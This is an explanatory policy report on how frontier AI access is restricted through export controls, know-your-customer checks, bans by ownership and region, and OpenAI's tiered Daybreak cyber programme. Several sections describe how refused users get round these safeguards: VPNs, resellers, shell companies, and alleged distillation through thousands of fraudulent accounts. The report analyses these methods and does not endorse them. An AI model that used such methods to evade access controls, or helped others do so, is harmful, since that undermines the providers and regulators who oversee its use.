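# Customer checks and export controls on frontier AI, and where refused users go

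## How access to frontier AI is restricted, and what a refused user can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and most people use them online, through a website or a program that sends requests to the developer's servers. Developers turn some customers away because of the country they are in, because of who owns their employer, or because they won't show an identity document. Governments have also begun to order refusals. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from every foreign national. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described this as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

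RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence institute, traces the practice of withholding models from part of the public back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with chosen partners. The usual aim is to prevent misuse, which includes breaking into computer systems, getting help with weapons, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). But refused users can look for the same help on other websites, so it is unclear whether access rules reduce misuse or move it out of sight.

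### Weights, service and chips

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run a copy and modify it without asking the developer. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep it on their own servers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put unpublished weights under export control. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), exporting the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations required a licence for every destination, and officials would presume against granting one outside a short list of countries, mostly close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

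When a model runs on the developer's servers, a control on its weights hardly affects the public, because the weights stay on those servers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would reach the developer's own foreign employees. Stopping a customer requires restricting the service itself, either the website or the application programming interface (API) through which a customer's software sends requests automatically. This is the restriction most users encounter, and it is the easiest to adjust, since the developer handles every request and can refuse it, log it, or close the account that sent it.

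The chips are the specialised processors that train and run models. A company can buy them or rent time on somebody else's, and for several years US rules treated the two very differently. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in the mid-2020s companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals too. Chip controls mostly affect those who want to train a model or serve one to thousands of people, and do little to stop someone who only wants an answer to a single question.

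They also do little about small models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed twenty ways of governing AI at the moment of use and rated them on evidence from large commercial providers. He treats open-weight models and models on a user's own hardware as a limit on the survey's coverage, because controls that depend on a provider don't work without one.

### What a rule can test

A rule that lets some people in and keeps others out has to test something about them. Five attributes come up again and again.

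| Attribute | Usual evidence | How a user fakes it | Rough cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Network address, billing country of the card, phone number | A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country | A few dollars a month |
| Identity | Passport or identity card, matched to a live picture of the face | A borrowed or bought account, forged papers | Moderate, with legal risk |
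| Nationality | Passport, plus proof of residence status | Another person's papers, or a go-between with the right passport | Much as for identity |
| Ownership | Company registers and shareholder records, up to the ultimate parent | A shell company or a nominee shareholder | Fees, paperwork and some weeks |
| Purpose | The customer's own statement, compared with later use | A false statement | Nothing, unless somebody watches the use |

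A stated purpose is the easiest of the five things on the list to fake, and location is the next easiest. This is a problem because purpose is the only one that bears directly on misuse, while the other four are proxies for it, some of them poor.

Nationality is hard to check. A user's location doesn't establish it (a Canadian may be in Boston, or an American in Paris), and US law doesn't go by passport alone. The University of Pittsburgh's compliance guide, *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, excludes green card holders and people with refugee status or asylum from the class of foreign persons, along with US citizens. Few online services hold records of citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic did not in June 2026, so it had to switch both models off for everybody. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow for the collection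 of citizenship data. Even good records about account holders would miss some users. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned clients that a foreign employee can reach a model through a company's internal tools or an automated agent, without logging in to the AI service.

An ownership test depends on documents held mostly by the customer, who may decline to produce them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that under the November 2026 chip rule, a data centre's failure to supply enough information about its customers is itself a red flag, which the chip exporter must resolve before going ahead.

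### The four steps of a customer check

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is the duty or practice of finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, and keeping that information up to date. KYC comes from banking. The international standard for banks, which the Caribbean anti-money-laundering body (CFATF) publishes as *Recommendation 10*, has four steps.

1. Identify. The provider asks who the customer is. For a company it also asks about the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.
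2. Verify. The provider compares the answers with documents or data from a reliable source independent of the customer.
3. Assess risk. The provider finds out what the customer wants the account for and decides how much scrutiny that customer needs. Banks count non-residents, oddly complex ownership and business without a face-to-face meeting as possible signs of higher risk, and companies on a stock exchange or public bodies as candidates for lighter checks.
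4. Monitor. The provider watches whether the customer's conduct fits what the customer said, and brings its records up to date.

A bank that cannot complete the check must refuse the customer or end the relationship, and should consider reporting its suspicion to the authorities.

These checks are harder to apply to AI than the list suggests. Banks treat not meeting a customer face to face as a possible warning sign, but AI companies almost never meet their customers that way. Banks may also rely on an identity they have already verified unless something gives them reason to doubt it, such as a sudden change in how the account is used. If an AI company did the same, an honest customer could pass every document check and then sell the account, which would stay open unless monitoring caught the sale.

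*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of anyone renting computing power above a threshold, collect a description of the project, keep logs tied to that identity, and refuse anyone who has not completed this process. That is feasible when there are few customers and each rents thousands of chips for weeks. Ansari notes that checks on the use of a finished model must handle enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. They also raise sharper privacy problems, since watching what people ask is more intrusive than watching how many chips they rent. By his count, fifteen of the twenty mechanisms he examined rely on technology that at least one large provider already has in production, but he found that this readiness holds only when the provider cooperates and the user has low to medium skill.

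### US export control in outline

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to a given country, person or use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS (2024) guidance for exporters, whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its end use and its end user. The department keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and separate public lists of companies and people with whom Americans may trade only under extra conditions, or not at all.

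BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines "export" to include both sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats the second kind, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague in Texas has legally exported them to Brazil. The University of Pittsburgh reads the rules as allowing a foreign person in the United States to operate a controlled machine without a licence, though access to the technology or source code behind it may require one.

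Most of these rules apply to everyone and are published first, but BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that specified transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately. The letter sets out the items or activities covered, how to apply and how BIS will review applications. It can cover items that were not previously controlled. A company that proceeds without a licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported a lawyer's observation that BIS was increasingly using the letters to act before its own rulemaking, and gave the example of chip companies that received them in 2022, before the general rule on chip exports to China appeared. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter.

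It is disputed whether a person abroad who types a question into a hosted model has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case that they have not. The user sees an answer, never the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distilling a model from its answers should then make access to it an export.

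On the other side, Rozenshtein points to the definition of "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber weapon might fit that definition. But this argument covers only particular answers, and it would support a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not block them. He adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. The bill had not become law by November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So export law applies well to the weights, arguably to some outputs, and poorly to ordinary use of the service.

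### Evasion, substitution and drop-out

Suppose Lena runs a two-person firm that tests small shops' websites for security holes, and her AI provider has just barred users in her country. She has roughly three options.

Lena can keep using the same model by hiding who or where she is, which is called evasion. A VPN, a foreign phone number and a cousin's bank card are often enough, or she can pay a reseller who has an account in a permitted country. The provider's records then list her as someone in Dublin. She can instead switch to another developer that accepts her, or download an open-weight model and run it on a computer in her office, which is called substitution. Or she can go back to testing by hand, and perhaps turn some clients away, which is called drop-out. Evasion and substitution together make up displacement, in which the activity continues somewhere the rule did not intend.

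If Lena were breaking into the shops' websites instead of protecting them, the rule would treat her the same way, because her location doesn't reveal her purpose. But she may well respond differently. It is at least plausible that a criminal, who is used to false names and expects to profit, would evade the rule while an honest tester would give up, an outcome nobody who wrote the rule wanted.

A user who evades a restriction through a reseller may also end up with a substitute model without noticing. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by which obscure facts it reliably recalls. In its audit of 28 reseller connections, seven did not match the advertised model, and the mismatches clustered among those claiming to sell the more expensive Claude models. Another audit, cited in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), found that about 46 percent of model identity checks on such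 unofficial services failed. These are small samples of a changing market, and neither figure gives the share of evading users who end up on the wrong model. Still, Lena may believe she has got around her old provider's restrictions while the reseller is serving her a cheaper model.

Countries can also switch to other models. RUSI expects restrictions to push governments toward open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and mentions that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. This is a forecast about incentives, with examples, not a measurement of what refused users did.

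### Accountable providers

How much displacement matters depends on where refused users go. An accountable provider knows its users, keeps records, acts on misuse, and answers to a regulator or a court. If Lena the burglar stays with such a provider under her own name, the provider may notice what she is doing and close her account, and an investigator can later obtain the logs. If she runs a downloaded model in her office, there are no logs to obtain.

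Being foreign and being less accountable are different properties. A French developer is foreign to an American, yet the European Union's AI Office can demand documents from it and evaluate its general-purpose models, and RUSI notes that these powers rest on published law. An American company's open-weight model running on a laptop in Ohio is domestic but has none of the four features. Sometimes the developer is unknown. On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many developers' models, free of charge and with no named vendor. Its users had no way of knowing whether its maker was foreign, what the maker did with their prompts, or which country's courts had jurisdiction over it.

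The fourth feature also depends on whose point of view is taken. A Chinese provider may identify every customer and respond promptly to Chinese regulators, but that does little to help a shopkeeper in Ohio whose website Lena has just emptied.

A provider that refuses a user can't see most of what she does next. If a developer bars a region and its abuse reports from that region fall to zero, the abusers there may have given up, or they may have bought VPNs or downloaded open-weight models. Finding out which happened takes evidence from elsewhere, such as traffic at rival services, demand for VPNs, downloads of open-weight models, or the number of victims.

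## Bans by region and ownership at US developers

Before September 2025 Anthropic already refused to sell to companies in China, but it knew that some had opened accounts through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. On 4 September it extended the ban to those subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using the Claude models if its ownership structure puts it under control from a place where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the company itself operates. A Chinese-controlled company can therefore no longer get access by incorporating in Singapore, and would have to disguise its shareholders to get round the rule.

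Anthropic's main argument is that the law can oblige a company under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic doubts that staff could easily refuse, wherever they work and whatever their own views. A subsidiary might therefore use Claude to build something that ends up serving the Chinese military. Anthropic added that subsidiaries could distil its models and use the results to compete with American and allied firms, which is as much a commercial worry as a security one.

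The argument seems strongest for AI laboratories and defence suppliers, but the rule covers far more companies. It bars a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Portugal that wants help with guests' emails, just as it bars Alibaba's research lab. Anthropic's announcement gave no estimate of the revenue it would lose or the number of customers it expected to turn away, so it is hard to say which kind of company the rule mostly affected.

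### An ownership chain with numbers

The one concrete test in the announcement bars any entity that is "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The announcement introduces this test with the word "includes", so majority ownership is one form of control among others, and a company that is 50% owned or less can still be banned.

Suppose Lantern, a software group headquartered in Hangzhou, owns 80 percent of a company in Singapore, and the Singapore company owns 60 percent of a company in Dublin. Lantern also owns 49 percent of a firm in Berlin, whose German founders own the rest, and 30 percent of a start-up in Toronto. A second Chinese company owns another 20 percent of the start-up.

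The rule clearly covers the Singapore company. Whether it covers the Dublin company depends on how indirect holdings are counted. Multiplying the stakes (80 percent × 60 percent) gives Lantern 48 percent of the Dublin company, just under the threshold. Counting link by link puts Lantern over it, because Lantern holds a majority of the Singapore company and is therefore credited with that company's whole 60 percent stake. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which method applies. Counting link by link fits the rule's purpose better, since Anthropic is concerned about control, and Lantern can normally appoint the Singapore company's board, which can appoint the Dublin company's.

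The Berlin firm passes the majority test because Lantern owns only 49 percent of it. It may still fail the wider test, depending on facts that a shareholder register may not show. If the founders hold the other 51 percent together and run the firm, Lantern is a large minority investor. But if that 51 percent is split among a dozen early employees who never vote as a group, or if Lantern has a contractual right to pick the chief executive, Lantern may well control the firm. A firm in which such an investor holds 49 percent therefore can't be sure in advance what Anthropic will decide.

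The Toronto start-up also passes, again subject to the wider test, because its Chinese ownership is exactly 50 percent and the majority test applies only above that. The majority test also doesn't cover individual owners. If a Chinese citizen who has moved to Toronto owns a whole company there, that company passes the majority test because its owner is a person, not a company headquartered in China.

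### OpenAI, Google and the Singapore subsidiaries

OpenAI and Google have set different limits. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that both were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both confirmed it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added Alibaba on 8 June 2026, and Alibaba sued over the listing on 23 June, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

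OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China and also restricts Hong Kong, but it lets some Chinese-owned companies use its tools in countries where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* quotes OpenAI's explanation that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google sells AI access in Singapore and Hong Kong, under terms that forbid distillation.

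The sales were lawful. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains that the 1260H list limits what the Defense Department may buy, and that US export law did not restrict AI sales to the subsidiaries of listed parents. Singapore is not a restricted destination either. The Council presents the sales as a sign that letting each developer choose its customers is failing, though OpenAI and Google broke no policy of their own. Both had decided to accept known subsidiaries in countries they could monitor, while Anthropic had decided not to.

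Anthropic's stricter policy is harder to enforce because the company has to learn who owns each corporate customer. Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a subsidiary can apply there and face another company's account checks. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, says Anthropic concedes that enforcement is difficult. The company began closing routes around the ban in early July 2026, ten months after announcing it.

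### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department has also written an ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule, but has not kept it in force. Exporters have long had to check customers against the Entity List, one of the department's public lists of restricted companies, but a legally separate subsidiary that wasn't on the list did not inherit its parent's restrictions. The Affiliates Rule extends those restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*. The department modelled the test on the one the Treasury uses for sanctions.

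The two ownership rules classify Lantern's holdings differently. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if Lantern and the second Chinese company are both on the Entity List. The table also adds an American subsidiary in Boston.

| Company and Chinese stake | Anthropic's majority test | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 80 percent | Barred | Restricted |
| Dublin, 60 percent through Singapore | Barred if Anthropic counts link by link | Restricted |
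| Berlin, 49 percent | Passes, but the wider control test may bar it | Not restricted |
| Toronto, 30 percent and 20 percent | Passes, at exactly 50 percent | Restricted |
| Boston, 100 percent | Barred | Not restricted, because the rule reaches only foreign companies |

The government's version is easier to predict. It counts ownership link by link and adds up the stakes of different listed owners. It depends only on ownership, so Lantern could control the Berlin firm through board seats without bringing it under the rule. That predictability helps honest exporters, but it also gives a restricted company an exact ownership threshold to stay below.

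BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year six weeks later. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, one day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without withdrawing or changing the rule. The delay is tied to a trade truce with China and has little to do with whether the rule works. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to the suspension in exchange for China pausing its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals, and the new date matches the end of the extended truce.

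The Atlantic Council recommends expanding the Affiliates Rule as a first step toward controlling access to frontier models. The rule would need considerable expansion to do this. It currently applies to subsidiaries of companies that are on the Entity List, on a list of military end users, or under certain sanctions designations. It does not extend to subsidiaries of companies on the 1260H list, so Alibaba's place on that list would not by itself bring the Singapore subsidiary under the rule. A licence requirement for exports would also apply only if answering a prompt from Singapore counts as an export, which is disputed.

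### Fraudulent accounts and distillation

If Anthropic is right, some barred users reached Claude without a subsidiary. In a letter dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI laboratory had run the largest distillation campaign it knew of against Claude. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that the campaign allegedly involved almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges (presumably one prompt and its answer each) between 22 April and 5 June. The campaign allegedly targeted abilities such as software engineering and long, many-step tasks.

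In February, before the letter, Anthropic had accused three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI had said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's data without permission to train a rival model.

Such a campaign would be hard to spot from each account's usage. If the June counts are right, the average account sent about 1,150 prompts over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a programmer using Claude at work could easily match. A few accounts may have been very busy and thousands of others nearly idle. A usage limit low enough to catch the average account would also annoy ordinary customers, so the developer has to look for what the accounts share, such as payment details or similar prompts.

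The counts and the link to Alibaba may be right, but they are allegations that rest on Anthropic's own records. The company also had an interest in making them, since its letter asked Congress to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about threats, to close loopholes in the chip controls, and to penalise Chinese laboratories that distil.

Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. It also hadn't answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when that paper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argues that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic is trying to hold back Chinese competitors. In its February post, Anthropic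 agrees that distillation is common, calling it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. It objects that the accounts broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Tian's argument is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't settle whether Alibaba's people opened the accounts.

These accounts should not be counted as displacement caused by the ownership rule. Both alleged campaigns came to light after September 2025, but Anthropic has published no comparable count from before then. Its terms also forbid copying a frontier model by distillation without permission, so a laboratory that wanted Claude's answers as training data would have had a reason to hide even if Anthropic sold freely in China. The rule removed the option of opening an account openly for legitimate use, which the operators in these allegations were not seeking.

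In the same month, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation and, according to InternetUA, informed the US authorities. OpenAI lets Alibaba's subsidiaries in under their own names and can cut them off by name, whereas Anthropic must first find the accounts. It is unclear whether this makes OpenAI's policy more effective, because OpenAI has not said how it identified the users, whether they had signed up openly, or how much they had collected before the suspension. Open accounts may have helped OpenAI catch them, or may have let them work undisturbed for longer.

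### What unofficial resellers deliver

A barred user who can't set up a subsidiary or a false account can still use a reseller, which sends each request to the developer from its own account.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched published research code for unofficial resellers of language model access. Among papers from two large 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which sent requests to at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched other projects for the same web addresses, which led them to 17 resellers and 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places where developers restrict access, such as China.

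This is about the most direct evidence available on what barred users do, and the users in it are academics running experiments. Because the search started from research papers, it could not have found criminals or rival laboratories. Some authors may not have been barred, since some resellers also charge less than the official price. But the share is high enough to suggest that region bans push a fair number of ordinary users into evasion.

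The services they end up using are not very accountable. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. Even an honest reseller can read everything that passes through it, because it has to decrypt each request before forwarding it.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services between September and December 2025 to find out whether buyers got the model they paid for. They bought access to eight models from each service and sent all 24 connections a fixed set of questions that different models answer in recognisably different ways. Eleven of the 24 failed to match the advertised model, which is the 46 percent failure rate mentioned earlier. The method was right 96 percent of the time on test connections where the researchers had installed the model themselves.

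Some mismatches were not obviously fraudulent. A connection sold as GPT-5 mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched its newer successor. Other cases were more worrying, such as the two connections sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Even that identification is uncertain, because the two scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, much closer than such a small model should. The method is probably better at detecting that a model is not the one advertised than at identifying which model the reseller is running.

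A connection could also pass the identity test and still give poor answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 percent through Google's own API to about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, to save money, the resellers had reduced how much the model reasons before it answers.

They tested no Claude models, so their results don't directly apply to customers whom Anthropic bars. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers that offered Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or both, using questions that the real model usually gets right and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave noticeably different answers from the official API for at least one model, and so did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. One cheap reseller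 got 41 percent of the Claude questions right, compared with 100 percent for Anthropic's own service.

There is only weak evidence that buyers should avoid cheap resellers. If price made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups would still appear about 7 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy among their 24 connections. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 pairs of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse, so a good result may not hold in later tests.

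The test can also miss partial substitution. In a simulation that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, the test flagged the substitution only 4 percent of the time. It flagged complete replacement every time. A reseller that occasionally mixes in a related model could therefore save money with little risk of discovery.

Resellers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and report how many tokens each request used. Five resellers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, account records showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. The extra tokens might come from hidden instructions that the reseller adds to each request or from false accounting, and the customer can't tell which.

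The sample is a poor match for barred users, though. Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States and chose resellers with English websites that took credit cards or PayPal. A researcher in Shanghai is more likely to use a Chinese-language service, which may be better or worse. Three audits, including the *KBF* audit, have now found discrepancies in between a quarter and a half of what they tested. Two counted connections and the other counted whole resellers, and none drew a random sample.

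### The comparison with spyware vendors

The Atlantic Council thinks policymakers have faced this problem before, with spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Some states never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The Council's Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors set up subsidiaries across borders to escape any one country's controls. When Israel's export controls restricted QuaDream, for example, the firm used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Council concludes that lists of names and countries don't change as companies restructure.

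The part about corporate structure applies well here. Lantern can set up a new subsidiary in a few weeks, and a list that names only its old ones will miss it. An ownership rule is meant to cover new subsidiaries too, but it works only if someone can find out who owns them.

The comparison works less well for the developers. In the spyware cases, the seller moved to escape its government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not moved, and in the Singapore sales the customer had the foreign office. A US rule on these sellers would apply whichever country the customer was in. A developer that hosts its own model can also cut off a subsidiary the day it learns who owns it, which is easier than taking back a copy of a program that has already been exported.

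Resellers resemble the spyware vendors much more closely. They often have no named owner, they can reopen under another name, and the developer whose model they sell may not know they exist. Chinese developers who publish open-weight models are a different problem because they were never under US jurisdiction. The Council concedes that restrictions on three American companies will achieve little if others can supply the same capabilities.

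The Council proposes regulating the whole chain. Resellers and large customers would have to disclose their owners, and officials would track the people who run restricted companies as well as the company names. This could work for a Singapore subsidiary with audited accounts, because it has a registered address and something to lose. But an anonymous reseller that already breaks the developer's terms has little reason to disclose its owners, so the developer would have to find and close its accounts, much as it does now.

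## Identity checks for cyber capabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic

Bans by region and ownership keep customers out of a service entirely. OpenAI and Anthropic also sort the customers they accept, because a model that can find security holes in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Ordinary accounts get a version that refuses much of this work, while people who can show who they are and what they do may get one that refuses less. Such programmes are usually called trusted access.

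OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from an attacker planning to exploit what the model finds. Filters that stop the attacker therefore also hinder the programmer. The programme is now called Daybreak, a name OpenAI introduced in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

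### What an applicant submits

Suppose Lena, the website tester, lives in a country where OpenAI offers Daybreak and applies for it as an individual. She must be at least 18 and have a paid ChatGPT plan. Under the instructions OpenAI had in place in November 2026, she then goes through four steps.

1. She turns on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. She registers two other ways of signing in. At least one must be a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret credential and never gives out a copy.
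2. She saves recovery keys in case she loses the device, and signs in again.
3. She proves her identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this involves a government identity document, KYC checks and other signals, such as the health of her device. An outside company, Persona, runs the verification.
4. She chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak and waits for OpenAI's decision.

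OpenAI may also ask what security work she does. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval.

The hardware key requirement first appeared in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), a post of 10 August that made a key compulsory for individual members from 1 September. OpenAI's later instructions give existing members until 1 October. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but return to ordinary access. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the owner can often copy it to another device.

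OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a different route for organisations. The company fills in a form, and Persona then emails the company's contact person to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of KYC. OpenAI does its own review and decides which tier the company may have. An administrator at the company must then switch on access for particular employees or software projects. A company that buys OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud still needs OpenAI's approval.

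So Lena has to show her passport, while an employee of a large bank may never show OpenAI any identification, because OpenAI knows the bank and relies on it to know its staff.

### What each tier unlocks

In June the programme had three levels, built around GPT-5.5. On 10 August OpenAI replaced the upper two with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In the table, penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission, and an exploit is a working method of using a security hole.

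| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
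| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Usual refusals | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber after a further approval |

For the riskiest work, at least, moving from Blue to Red makes a much bigger difference than moving from an ordinary account to Blue. In August OpenAI published results from an internal test of how often a model responds to requests for things like exploit chains or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them on an ordinary account and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 percent, up from 57.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

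Blue makes so little difference here because it removes the filters around the model but not the model's trained reluctance. The test uses the kind of request Red is meant for, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or patching, where the benefit may be considerable.

These numbers matter because Lena can no longer apply for Red. In an August post, OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By November, its help pages limited Red to approved businesses, though a few individuals kept access as exceptions. Lena also gets the usual refusals on GPT-6 Astra and all newer models. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue members, but for now an independent tester who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model.

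It isn't clear whether Lena may use Blue for her business. She tests systems she doesn't own with explicit authorisation, which OpenAI allows members to do. But its guide for organisations restricts use to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which would cover her business. The exclusion can't be a blanket one, because SpecterOps, a security firm, was among the first members and supplied a testimonial for the August post. OpenAI sends people with outward-facing uses to a separate partner programme.

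OpenAI has not published an exact membership figure. It says that "thousands" of security professionals take part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises November reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. According to the same article, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, which is offered to the top tier, found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

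### Monitoring and loss of access

Members agree to a policy against cyber abuse, and OpenAI continues to monitor them after approval. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology vendor WWT, lists ransomware, mass data theft and the remote control of hacked machines among the uses that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes still block for everyone. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added more frequent check-ins from the model to the company when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

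This monitoring conflicts with Zero Data Retention, a service many businesses want, under which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers. Misuse often becomes apparent only over many requests, each harmless on its own, so a developer that keeps nothing will find it harder to spot. Daybreak approval doesn't include Zero Data Retention. A customer that already has it and wants to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API generally has to set up Private Safety Processing, which presumably lets safety checks run without ordinary storage of the traffic. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has registered.

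Members can lose access without doing anything suspicious. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, an individual can lose approval by letting an eligible plan lapse, turning off Advanced Account Security or removing the last qualifying hardware key. Correcting the problem doesn't restore access. Someone who lost it over account security has to verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI doesn't promise approval. Members who lose every key and every recovery key may permanently lose the whole account, because support staff can't bypass the protection.

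### Project Glasswing and selection by invitation

When Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, it instead chose a limited number of companies and organisations to receive access, so that they could secure critical software and infrastructure. It called this programme Project Glasswing. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reports that Anthropic widened the group in June to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries. Within two weeks, the US government's order on Mythos 5 had restricted what Anthropic could offer foreign partners.

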